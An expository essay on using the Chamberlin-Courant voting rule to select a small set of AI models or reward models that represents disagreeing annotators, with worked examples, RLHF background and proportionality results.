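# Choosing a few AI models to represent many annotators: the Chamberlin-Courant rule with partial rankings

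## The rule and the problem it is meant to solve

The Chamberlin-Courant rule elects a committee from ranked ballots. A committee gets points from each voter according to how highly that voter ranks their favourite member of it, and the committee with the most points wins. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant of the University of Michigan proposed the rule in 1983 as a means of proportional representation. It can also pick a small set of AI models for people who disagree about how an AI should behave. The voters are then annotators, the people whose judgments of AI outputs developers use to train or choose models. The candidates are language models, the reward models that help to train them, or behaviour profiles, which are descriptions of how a model should act.

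The reason for wanting a set at all, and not just one good model, lies in how developers turn human judgments into training.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard technique, RLHF for short, into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. Next, they collect preference data by having annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and they use many of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training, and another part rewards answers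 that a program can check. Developers still use human preferences, though. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(y) is the score of response y, the formula puts the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response z at

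P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

When two scores are equal, either side is equally likely to win, and as the gap widens, the higher-scoring side becomes more likely to win. The formula has no term for the annotator. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared standard. This does little harm when the conflicts come from carelessness, but it matters a good deal when annotators want different things.

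### Why one reward model sides with the larger group

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a simple case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. With enough data, the reward model reproduces that 60% by scoring the direct response about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). The minority still affects the scores at this stage, because the gap would be wider without it.

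It is lost in the last step. Under the usual training objective, which Halpern and colleagues set out, the ideal language model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours reward. If both kinds of response start out equally likely, the trained model gives direct responses 60% of the time at β = 1, as the annotators would. At β = 10 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, roughly 58 to 1, so about 98% of responses are direct. Gârbacea's conclusion that training on averaged preferences optimises for directness therefore holds when β is large, but much less when β is small.

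When there are more than two responses to compare, fitting a reward model implicitly applies a voting rule. A ranking of m responses gives a Borda score of m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that a reward model with unlimited comparisons, free to score every response separately, ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores if the comparisons cover the responses evenly. Otherwise the scores are weighted. Under Borda scoring, a response that everyone finds acceptable can beat one that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Some developers instead reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting, and the order then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

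Saying that a pooled reward model sides with the majority is a slight simplification, because it may settle on a compromise if one exists. When two camps hold opposite views, there is no compromise. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes six language models, *a* to *f*, which 60% of users rank in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The pooled ranking is the majority's list, so a user from the 40% who tries the top three finds only models they dislike. The paper then constructs another population in which every pair of models splits the users in the same proportions, yet the top three include every user's favourite. No method that uses only the pooled percentages can tell these two populations apart, although the same top three serve the second very well and leave out 40% of the first.

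Experiments agree with the theory, though the clearest of them used simulated annotators. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, and trained one reward model on mixtures of their preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted the choices of the group that would become the minority 70% of the time. Most of the drop in accuracy for that group came at a ratio of two to one, where it fell to 49%. At ten to one it was 42%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 73% at two to one and then stayed about level.

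In a smaller test with the older model GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. The trained model wrote long, positive reviews. When Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained for the worse-served group, the model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Training with a single reward model can therefore leave a minority's preference unmet even when it could be met with little loss to the majority.

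Evidence from reward models in use is less direct. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models' scores on opinion-survey questions with the answers of demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order of closeness, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. So these models favour some people's opinions over others'. But the study compared the models with survey respondents, not with the annotators behind each model, so it cannot confirm that the favoured groups were the majority in the training data.

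### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reflect several differing sets of human values instead of one average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three forms of it, and a recent survey, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, keeps the same three:

- Overton pluralism: the system presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
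- Steerable pluralism: the system faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies.
- Distributional pluralism: the system gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic system presents the case for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping things as they are. When a steerable system is told to put people with limited mobility first, it argues consistently from that priority. If half the population wants broad expansion, a distributional system gives that answer half the time.

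These definitions describe what a system does but don't specify how many models it uses. Chakraborty and colleagues use one model and train it for whichever group currently fares worst. That worked for short, cheerful reviews, but it is less useful when one group wants caveats in an answer and the other wants them removed. Gârbacea argues for the other extreme, a system that adapts to each person within common safety limits. A committee of a few models lies in between, and its candidates can be built with ordinary methods. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, starts from the premise that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. It continues training that model on a minority's data to obtain a specialised one. Repeating this for several groups would produce a pool of candidates. A committee also needs a router to decide which member serves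 a given user or request.

### What Chamberlin and Courant proposed

In *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, Chamberlin and Courant (1983) complained that social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, had almost ignored representation. In their view, proportional representation is distinctive because it seeks to make deliberations representative, as well as decisions.

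An assembly makes representative decisions if every vote goes the way a referendum would have gone, even if all its members come from the majority. But in that case nobody argues the minority's case before the vote. For deliberation to be representative, each voter needs a member who speaks for them reasonably well, and a second or third such member matters much less.

Their rule puts this into a formula. Let there be m options and k seats, and let rankᵢ(c) be the place that annotator i gives to option c, with 1 for the top. Then choose the set W of size k that maximises

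Σᵢ max { m − rankᵢ(c) : c in W }

The term m − rankᵢ(c) is the Borda score. The maximum is the score of annotator i's representative, the committee member i ranks highest, and the sum runs over all annotators. Chamberlin and Courant called the resulting body "maximally representative" and proved that the rule meets four standard conditions that simple majority decision and the Borda rule also meet.

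With k = 1, the same member represents every annotator, so the formula reduces to the Borda rule, and its winner is the option that an idealised pooled reward model would score highest. In this sense, existing practice is the one-seat case. With more seats, the formula differs from the Borda rule because it gives no credit for a second good option to an annotator who already has a better one. It also does not limit how many annotators one member may represent. Lu and Boutilier's *Multi-winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences* mentions a 1995 variant by Burt Monroe that requires each member to represent roughly the same number of voters, even if some voters are then represented by a member who is not their favourite.

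In an approval version of the rule, annotators mark the options they find acceptable instead of ranking them. The rule then picks the committee that maximizes the number of annotators who approve of at least one member.

### Thirteen annotators and four models

Suppose that thirteen annotators have ranked four candidate models, A, B, C and D, and that there is room for two.

- Five annotators rank them A, D, B, C.
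- Five rank them B, D, A, C.
- Three rank them C, D, A, B.

A first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. The Borda totals are:

- D: 5 × 2 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 26
- A: 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 23
- B: 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 20
- C: 5 × 0 + 5 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9

D is everybody's second choice. It beats A and B by eight votes to five each and C by ten to three, so it comes top whether a developer pools the raw comparisons or takes a majority vote on each pair. D is therefore a sensible pick as a single model for everyone.

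To fill two seats, the Chamberlin-Courant rule compares whole pairs. A simpler method would take the two candidates with the highest totals, D and A. In the table, the letter in brackets is each group's representative.

| Committee | Five with A first | Five with B first | Three with C first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 × 3 = 15 (A) | 5 × 3 = 15 (B) | 3 × 1 = 3 (A) | 33 |
| A and D | 5 × 3 = 15 (A) | 5 × 2 = 10 (D) | 3 × 2 = 6 (D) | 31 |
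| B and D | 5 × 2 = 10 (D) | 5 × 3 = 15 (B) | 3 × 2 = 6 (D) | 31 |
| A and C | 5 × 3 = 15 (A) | 5 × 1 = 5 (A) | 3 × 3 = 9 (C) | 29 |
| B and C | 5 × 1 = 5 (B) | 5 × 3 = 15 (B) | 3 × 3 = 9 (C) | 29 |
| C and D | 5 × 2 = 10 (D) | 5 × 2 = 10 (D) | 3 × 3 = 9 (C) | 29 |

A and B win with 33 points, and D, the compromise model and best single choice, drops out. A represents eight annotators: the five who rank it first and three who would have preferred C. B represents the other five. Compared with the committee of A and D, five annotators get their first choice instead of their second, which adds 5 points, and three get their third choice instead of their second, which subtracts 3. The change raises the total by 2 points, though it may be unfair to the three.

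The approval version can give different results on the same preferences, depending on where annotators draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If everyone approves only their first choice, A and B again win, covering ten of the thirteen annotators. If everyone approves their top two, any pair that includes D covers all thirteen, while A and B still cover ten.

### Truncated rankings and sparse comparisons

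Each of these thirteen annotators ranked every model. Often people do not, and their answers can be incomplete in two different ways.

A truncated ranking stops early, and the unlisted options are usually taken to be worse than the listed ones. *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* (Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune, 2024) studies Scottish local elections, where voters may rank as many or as few candidates as they like. About 14% of the ballots name a single candidate. An annotator who writes "A, D" and stops has likewise placed B and C below D, in an unknown order, and a further convention is needed to set how many points they get.

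Sparse comparisons are judgments on only the few options an annotator was shown. LMArena, a website that ranks language models by user votes, collects comparisons like these. A user types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models, and indicates which is better. If the models are B and C and the user picks B, the vote doesn't show what the user thinks of A or D, either of which could be the user's favourite.

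Lu and Boutilier represent both kinds of answer as a set of consistent pairwise preferences, and call any full ranking that agrees with the set a completion. Of the 24 possible rankings of four models, two are completions of the truncated ballot "A, D" and twelve are completions of the single vote for B over C.

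## Conceptual argument: does the aim carry over from legislators to models?

An annotator's judgments, complete or not, take the place of a ballot. The other parts of an election also need counterparts, and some of these differ considerably from the originals. Whether the rule's aim carries over depends mostly on how a developer uses the committee of models. The formula suits a menu from which each user gets one model, but is much less suited to a group of models that jointly produce every answer. Chamberlin and Courant had a third use in mind, an assembly that debates and then votes.

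### Voters, candidates and seats

Voters live under the government they elect, but annotators often judge outputs for pay, and most people who later use the model have never annotated anything. The survey by Halpern and colleagues lists three ways a preference model has to generalise: from the responses annotators saw to new responses, from their prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to a broader population of users. Elections involve something like the first two, because a voter has to guess how a candidate will act on issues that haven't come up yet, but they have hardly any counterpart to the third.

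Politicians put themselves forward, whereas developers build the candidate models and decide which ones annotators see. A group that no politician represents can run its own candidate, but annotators usually can't add a model. If every model in the pool is terse, no selection rule will help the annotators who want caveats.

A developer can also change the result by adding near copies of one model to the pool. Take the thirteen annotators and four models from the earlier example, where A and B won with 33 points. Now add D2, a slightly retrained copy of D that everyone ranks just below D. With five candidates, a first place is worth 4 points. A and B now score 43, but A and D score 44, as do B and D, so adding the copy gives D, the compromise model, a seat. Halpern and colleagues describe the same weakness in reward models, where adding paraphrases of one response can shift the scores of the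 others. Developers can merge exact copies before they count, but near copies are harder to deal with.

A constitution usually fixes the number of seats in a parliament. The number of models depends partly on cost, because someone has to train, test and maintain each one. Lu and Boutilier's *Budgeted Social Choice* extends the problem by giving each option a fixed cost and a cost per use. A company choosing products, for example, would then add another product only if the gain in satisfaction outweighed the expense.

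### What annotators can inspect

An annotator can read a behaviour profile, much as a voter reads a manifesto, and rank it against others by the values it describes. But a profile leaves a lot open. If it requires both candour and tact, someone still has to decide which gives way when they conflict. Halpern and colleagues make this point about constitutions, the written principles on which some developers train models. They argue that writing a constitution already means combining people's views, and that applying it takes discretion. Two models built from the same profile may therefore behave differently, and the annotator has ranked only the profile, not the models.

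Annotators can judge the actual behaviour of finished models, but only a small sample of it. A ranking of finished models best reflects what users will get. It is also the most expensive to collect, because the developer has to train every candidate first. Huang, Kehne and Yang (2026), in *Proportionality from Low-Dimensional Approval Data*, consider proportional representation a plausible standard for choosing sets of models, but they start from the problem that people can't judge every candidate in a large pool.

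Nobody can read a reward model in this way, but a developer can rank reward models on an annotator's behalf by counting how often each one agrees with choices the annotator has already made. This takes little effort and works on existing data. But two reward models can rank responses in the same order with different gaps between their scores, and the gaps affect training. In the earlier case of direct and nuanced responses, a wider gap would have let direct answers take over even under gentler training. As Halpern and colleagues warn, a reward model that combines preferences well need not produce a language model that does. The reward model that agrees most with an annotator may not produce the language model the annotator would like best. A sensible compromise would be to use the reward model rankings to narrow the pool, then have annotators compare the resulting language models.

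### A menu with one model for each user

*Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) compares three reasons for choosing a committee: to fill a parliament, to shortlist applicants for a job, and to pick films for a long flight. If two applicants are very similar, a shortlist should normally include both or neither. An airline should take at most one of two similar films, because the aim is for each passenger to find something satisfying. One film can also draw far more viewers than another without this being a problem, whereas members of a parliament should each represent roughly the same number of voters.

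A menu of models is like the airline's selection. Lu and Boutilier consider a company that can offer only a few products, where each customer uses the one they like best. This leads them to exactly the formula Chamberlin and Courant proposed for elections. They suggest such a menu is useful when privacy concerns or a lack of data make it hard to tailor the choice to each person, and both difficulties arise with AI models.

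The menu still needs a scoring scheme. *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (2017) uses the airline example to separate three cases. If only a passenger's favourite film satisfies them, the airline can count first places. If any of several good films satisfies them, the approval version of Chamberlin-Courant is the natural choice. If satisfaction falls by equal steps down the ranking, the Borda version fits. I doubt equal steps are right for models in general, because three candidates might differ only in tone while the fourth refuses to discuss the user's religion.

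### An ensemble whose members share the work

If a system instead draws a member at random for each request, an annotator gets the average of the members rather than the best of them. If A and B each answer half the requests from the thirteen annotators, they earn 21.5 points, the average of their Borda totals, instead of 33. D alone earns 26. A developer who picked A and B with the Chamberlin-Courant rule and then alternated between them would therefore serve these annotators worse than one who gave everyone D.

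In *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, Skowron (2016) proves a more general version of this for committees that decide on issues. If a randomly drawn member decides, the best committee consists of the candidates with the highest individual totals. If the members take a majority vote, the best committee is the one for which the largest number of voters approve of at least half the members. The approval version of Chamberlin-Courant is best in a narrower case, where the committee can act only unanimously and every voter wants to stop something, because one sympathetic member is then enough to stop it. The rule might therefore suit a panel of models that vets responses, if any one model can block a response.

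These proofs assume that each voter cares about a single issue and knows how every candidate would vote on it. Without that assumption, the rule did better. Skowron simulated 500 voters and 500 candidates spread along a line, with committees of 51 members. When the committees decided by majority vote, the one chosen by a step-by-step version of Chamberlin-Courant gave voters about the same total satisfaction as the other committees and spread it more evenly. On real preference data, it also gave the highest total satisfaction.

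But a committee of three cannot mirror a population as well as one of 51 can. One of Skowron's own examples has three seats and equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing voters. A committee with one member from each camp decides as the voters wish 58% of the time on average. A committee of three centrists does so 67% of the time, because it always satisfies the centrist voters and serves the others no worse than the mixed committee does.

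People who propose ensembles of models often have a goal other than maximizing each user's satisfaction. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small set of weighted reward models. For any two responses, the weighted share of reward models that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. Each reward model produces its own language model, and the system can sample from these according to the weights. Over many requests, this keeps the answers varied, which is useful in creative work.

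The weights are essential here, and the Chamberlin-Courant formula doesn't supply them. But it does link each member to particular annotators, which the calibrated ensemble doesn't do. Because pooled percentages can't show which groups produced them, Halpern and colleagues accept any ensemble that fits them. Their ensemble could match the overall pattern of disagreement even if no member closely matched any actual annotator.

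### An assembly that debates and votes

Hinz (2022), in *Proportional representation*, a philosophy thesis on fairness to voters, explains the reasoning behind the 1983 proposal. Chamberlin and Courant's ideal was direct democracy, where everyone may speak before everyone votes, but people need not speak if someone else has already expressed their view. An assembly can work the same way, with one speaker for each view, however many people hold it.

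Citing the 1983 paper, Hinz reports that Chamberlin and Courant weighted each representative's vote in the assembly by the number of people represented, so that the majority's will would prevail. In the thesis's example, 1,000 voters fill two seats. The rule elects *a*, the favourite of 220 voters, and *b*, the favourite of the other 780. With one vote each, the two could tie, so weighting the votes ensures that *b* wins. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2013) also recommends weighted voting for a parliament chosen by this rule. Monroe's variant needs no such weights because its groups are roughly equal in size.

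If A and B voted on which response to send to a user, A would have eight votes and B five, so A would always win. Three of A's votes would come from annotators who rank it third out of four, because a model gets one vote for each annotator it represents, however low that annotator ranks it. If the committee had a third seat, A and B would have five votes each and C three. Any two models could then outvote the third, so C would have as much power as A or B despite representing fewer annotators.

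Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, study this difference between votes and influence in assemblies whose delegates represent groups of different sizes. As the number of delegates grows, a delegate's chance of deciding the outcome becomes proportional to their voting weight multiplied by a term for how likely they are to hold a position at the political centre. This result is for large assemblies, so voting weights are a poor guide to influence in a committee of two or three models. When the models are offered as a menu, the weights serve only to predict how much traffic each model will get.

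Language models can exchange arguments, but as Hinz explains, Chamberlin and Courant also expected a representative to respond to other people's views much as the voter would, and so end up voting as the voter would. A ranking of finished responses contains no evidence about how a model's answers change in response to arguments.

It may be better to leave the deliberation to people. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh suggest showing several responses when preferences are legitimately contested. The Chamberlin-Courant rule helps with this because it favours sets in which each annotator finds something close to their own view. But the other answers in the set add nothing to the score for that annotator, and a reader who wants to think a question through may learn most from those.

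### Matching new users to models

New users arrive without rankings, so the router needs some other way to match them to a model.

The simplest way to match users with models is to let them try each one and keep the best, as on the leaderboard that Haghtalab and colleagues describe. This is open and requires no guesswork about the person, but it takes time, and one or two responses may give a poor idea of a model. A system could instead ask users what they want and pick the model whose description fits best, one use that Halpern and colleagues suggest for their ensemble. They are wary of sorting people by demographic group. Demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

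Router mistakes can change which committee is best. The table gives the expected points from the thirteen annotators if the router sends each to the better of two models with the probability shown, and otherwise to the worse one.

| Models offered | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| A and D | 24.5 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 31 |
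| A and B | 21.5 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 33 |

If the router is less than about 62% accurate, the developer should give everyone D. From there to 80%, A and D are the best pair, because a user who gets D by mistake loses little. A and B, the committee the rule selects, are best only above 80%. The formula in effect assumes a perfect router, so a developer with an imperfect one should account for its error rate when choosing the committee.

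### Taste, values and changing tasks

Haghtalab and colleagues mention several goals people have for language models: safety or creativity, conciseness or thoroughness, formality or warmth. A vote for one response over another could reflect any of these. An annotator might choose a model for its friendly tone without noticing its politics. This does little harm when the models are offered as a menu, since there is nothing wrong with giving people a tone they like. It becomes a problem if the developer says that the committee represents different moral outlooks.

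One remedy is to ask narrower questions. Shapira and colleagues observe that people find it easier to compare responses on one objective than on all of them at once. A developer interested in values could ask about honesty or respect for privacy separately from style, or show annotators responses that differ in substance but match in length and tone.

Preferences can also change with the task. The same person may want caveats in medical advice but not in a recipe. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by making the task part of the user's type, so that one person with two tasks counts as two types of user, each with a fixed ranking. This keeps the mathematics valid, but it can change how much each person's preferences count. If the developer samples by request, someone who uses the system a hundred times a day counts a hundred times as much as someone who uses it once a day.

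Hinz similarly doubts that exactly one politician could represent all of a voter's interests. Models have an advantage here because a router can send the same person to different committee members for different tasks, though it then has to recognise the task as well as the person.

### Objections to serving different people different models

Giving people models that match their outlook could reinforce what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues raise this worry about extreme personalisation, citing echo chambers and polarisation, and give it as a reason to keep the number of models small. Limiting the number seems to me only a partial answer.

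A small committee limits the number of echo chambers, but each one may hold more people, and two models split along party lines could divide the public more sharply than a thousand personal models. It would help more than keeping the committee small to let the models differ in tone, emphasis and contested judgments while holding them to the same standard of factual accuracy, and to let users see and switch between them.

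A more serious objection is that the rule can give a seat to a model most people find harmful. With three seats, the rule would choose A, B and C, which gives all thirteen annotators their first choice and the maximum score of 39, even though ten of them rank C last. That is acceptable if C merely has an odd sense of humour, but the ten have good reason to object if C helps its users harass their neighbours. Their low ranking of C does not lower the committee's score in either case, because the formula counts only each annotator's favourite on the committee.

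The comparison with films fails here because a passenger loses nothing when someone in the next row watches a bad film, whereas people do suffer from what others do with AI models. Many of those people will be neither annotators nor users. A more representative set of annotators would include more of them, but their objections would still not lower the score.

The natural reply is to screen candidates before selection, so that the rule chooses only among models that have passed the same safety tests. This deals with the worst cases, but someone must decide what counts as passing. The Chamberlin-Courant rule can't settle that, because a standard that binds every model is a single collective decision, and groups can't each have a separate representative for it.

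Developers also cannot simply remove unpopular models. Halpern and colleagues prove that their ensembles can drop extreme outliers, which are reward models that disagree with annotators far more often than the best possible single model, with a limited loss of calibration. In one version of the result, outliers disagree more than five times as often, plus a margin, and make up at most a quarter of the ensemble's weight. But if the best single model disagrees with annotators 20% of the time, five times that is 100%, so no model can count as an outlier. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly where people largely agree. Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm, since annotators may disagree more with a model that reflects a harmless minority taste than with one that reflects a popular prejudice.

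Hinz mentions the criticism that the two-seat example is unfair because 220 voters get as many seats as 780. This criticism has some force in a parliament, where seats are a share of power, and weighted voting is meant to address it. On a menu of models, the larger group loses nothing when the smaller one gets a model it likes, unless that seat could have gone to a model that would have served the larger group better. How large a group must be to secure a seat is a separate question that requires proofs.

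### What it means for a model to represent someone

Under the formula, A counts as representing even the annotators who rank it third out of four. In politics, representation usually implies more. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which Chamberlin and Courant cite, describes representing people as acting in their interest and being responsive to them. Elected representatives also get their authority from voters, who can remove them at the next election. Annotators may not know that their judgments will help choose a model, and they cannot vote it out.

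The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a looser relation, which he calls indicative representation, in which the representative's attitudes are a sign of the public's. He extends the idea to officials such as central bankers. A blog post, *“Representation and Randomness,” Part One* (2010), objects that there is no reason to expect the Federal Reserve to do what the public would do if it decided directly. Officials may have a duty to serve the public interest, but that doesn't make their decisions a guide to what the public would decide.

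Likewise, a model that gives people useful answers may not reliably predict what they would decide for themselves. An annotator's rankings can show that they preferred one model's responses to those of the other candidates on the kinds of prompt they saw. To show that the model shares the annotator's values, a developer would need to test both on new moral questions, with differences of style removed, and compare their choices.

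## What is proved about who gets represented

When every annotator has ranked every option, the Chamberlin-Courant rule provably represents the average annotator well, but it can leave out a model that more than half of the annotators rank first.

### Coverage instead of shares

If a developer draws k of m models at random, an annotator's favourite among them will stand, on average, at place (m + 1)/(k + 1) in that annotator's ranking. *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* (Munagala, Shen and Wang, 2021) uses this figure as a benchmark. The rule picks the committee with the best average, so it does at least as well as a random draw does on average. With twelve models and a committee of three, representatives stand at place 3.25 or better on average. If every possible ranking is equally common, no committee can beat the benchmark.

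The average is a poor guide to how seats are divided between groups. Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017), in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, describe sixteen voters who fill four seats. Eight support party X and rank its candidates x1, x2, x3 and x4 at the top, in that order. Four voters do the same for party Y and four for party Z. Once x1, y1 and z1 have seats, everyone has their first choice, and the fourth seat adds no points whoever gets it. It could go to x2, but it could equally go to z2, which would give party Z two seats for its four voters and party X one seat for its eight.

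Hinz traces the disagreement over such outcomes to two ideas of fairness. The philosopher Michael Dummett wanted elections to be fair to groups, so that any large enough minority gets its share. Chamberlin and Courant started from the individual's claim to one representative who is as good as possible.

The individual's claim fits a menu of models, since all eight supporters of x1 can use it at the same time. It fits less well if people want more than one model, perhaps for a second opinion or as a fallback when the developer retires the first. A second model they like also gives some protection if a ranking put the wrong one on top. Munagala and colleagues study a generalisation that covers these cases by adding up the scores of each voter's best s members instead of counting only the best one. If s equals the number of seats, this means picking the models with the highest Borda totals.

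### Solid coalitions

Proportionality for solid coalitions states Dummett's idea exactly. A solid coalition is a group of annotators who all rank some set of options above everything outside it, though they may disagree about the order within the set. Let n be the number of annotators. If the coalition has more than ℓ × n/(k + 1) members, the committee must include at least ℓ options from its set, or the whole set if it has fewer than ℓ. A weaker version requires this only for coalitions of at least ℓ × n/k members.

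An election that Hinz uses for another purpose shows how the Chamberlin-Courant rule fails the criterion. Three seats are open, and 99 voters rank six candidates:

- 24 voters rank them a, b, c, d, e, f.
- One voter ranks them c, b, a, f, e, d.
- 74 voters rank them f, e, d, c, b, a.

The group of 74 is larger than 2 × 99/4 = 49.5, so the criterion requires seats for both of its top two candidates, f and e. The rule instead chooses a, c and f, because that gives all 99 voters their first choice. The seat required for e goes to a candidate that only one voter ranks first. If the winners form a menu from which each voter picks one option, the 74 have no reason to object, since they can all pick f. In an assembly with one vote per member, a and c, who represent 25 voters, could outvote f.

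Meeting the criterion does not guarantee a good result for everyone either. Hinz's discussion implies that a committee of c, e and f would meet it in this election, because the first 25 voters form a coalition for a, b and c, and electing any one of these is enough. That committee would leave 24 people with their third choice for the benefit of one.

In other cases the members of the neglected coalition do lose something. Elkind and colleagues give an example with nine voters, seven candidates and three seats. Two voters begin their rankings a, e, d, two begin b, f, d, and two begin c, g, d. The other three rank d first, and their second choices are a, b and c respectively. Since a third of the voters rank d first, even the laxer version requires a seat for d. But the committee of a, b and c scores 51 points, and no committee with d scores more than 50. Replacing c with d would move three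 voters from their second choice to their first, but two from their first to their third.

A developer who wants the guarantee needs a different rule. *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, by Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, names three established rules that provide it, the best known being the single transferable vote. Ballots from the Scottish local elections offer a way to check whether Chamberlin-Courant often fails in practice.

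### Justified representation

The approval version of the rule represents groups better. A committee provides justified representation if, in every group of n/k or more annotators who all approve some option, at least one annotator approves a committee member.

The approval version always passes this test. Suppose it failed. Then n/k annotators with no approved member on the committee would all approve the same option c. The k members would satisfy at most n − n/k annotators, so at least one member would be the only approved one for fewer than n/k annotators. Replacing that member with c would satisfy more annotators in total, which is impossible because the rule picks the committee that satisfies the most.

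This guarantees a group only one member. A stronger condition, extended justified representation, gives larger groups a claim to several. If the sixteen voters each approve their own party's four candidates, the committee of x1, y1, z1 and z2 includes at least one candidate each voter approves, so giving party X a second seat would not raise the score under the approval version.

### Local stability

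Rankings don't show which options an annotator finds acceptable. Aziz and colleagues therefore compare the committee with each option outside it. A committee of k members is locally stable if, for each unchosen option, at most 1/k of the annotators prefer it to every member. Most of their results use a stricter threshold of 1/(k + 1).

Haghtalab and colleagues apply the 1/k version to language models. In their example, 60% of users rank six models in order from *a* to *f*, and 40% rank them in reverse. The pooled top three is unstable because 40% of users prefer *f* to all three. A Chamberlin-Courant committee of three would include both *a* and *f* and be stable.

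The rule does not always manage this. Suppose 100 annotators choose two of seven models:

- 26 rank X first and Y second.
- 25 rank X first and Z second.
- 25 rank Y first, then two models that nobody else likes, then X.
- 24 rank Z first, then two other models that nobody else likes, then X.

The rule picks Y and Z. X's 51 supporters then get their second choice, for a penalty of one point each. Any pair that includes X would leave the third or fourth group without any of its top three, for a penalty of at least 24 × 3 = 72 points. So X doesn't get a seat, even though a majority ranks it first.

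The 51 lose only one place each, but the result depends entirely on the Borda assumption that every step down a ranking is an equal loss. Munagala and colleagues prove that in large enough elections, the share of voters who prefer the same outsider can exceed 1/k by any factor.

Conversely, every stable committee scores fairly well under the Chamberlin-Courant rule. An annotator whose representative is in place r prefers r − 1 outsiders to the whole committee. If each of the m − k outsiders has at most n/k such supporters, the average of r is at most 1 + (m − k)/k = m/k. With twelve models and three seats, the average place of an annotator's representative is therefore 4 or better in a stable committee, compared with 3.25 under the rule itself.

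*Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) and *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) both prove that a large group cannot expose a further weakness by proposing several models at once, as long as people judge a committee by their favourite member. If more than 2/k of annotators prefer some pair of models outside the committee to the committee itself, then more than 1/k of annotators share a favourite within that pair, and the simple test already detects them.

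### When no stable committee exists

A developer can't switch to a rule that always finds a stable committee, because some elections have none. Aziz and colleagues construct an election with twenty voters and five seats, where a committee fails the stricter threshold if any four voters prefer the same outsider to every member. Eight voters care about a and b, and four of them put each one first. Six others care about x, y and z: two rank them x, y, z, two rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. If only x gets a seat, four of these six prefer z to x. The same problem arises if only y or only z gets a seat, so this trio needs two seats. Another six voters have the same pattern of preferences over a second trio, which also needs two. That leaves one seat for a and b, and the four voters who put the excluded candidate first prefer it to every member of the committee.

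*Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) concludes that Chamberlin-Courant, like any rule that returns one definite committee, cannot always produce a stable outcome. Munagala and colleagues cite two proofs about how close to stable a committee can be. One shows that some committee always keeps the share of voters supporting any outsider below 16/k, where k is the committee size, and the other shows that no bound below 2/k can always be met. Haghtalab and colleagues get close to the 16/k bound using a limited number of comparisons per user. But when a committee has sixteen members or fewer, 16/k is at least 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

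*MILP the Gap* (2026) has a more useful result for menus of at most eight options. There is always a committee of k members for which no more than 2/(k + 1) of voters back any one outsider. That is at most half the voters with three seats and a third with five.

Stability is also easier to achieve when the models can be ordered along a line, for instance from most cautious to most permissive, and each annotator likes models less the further they are from a personal ideal. Aziz and colleagues prove that a stable committee always exists in this case. To find one, they order the annotators by the position of their favourite models and choose the favourites of annotators at regular intervals. For 99 annotators and two seats, those are the favourites of the 34th and 68th annotators.

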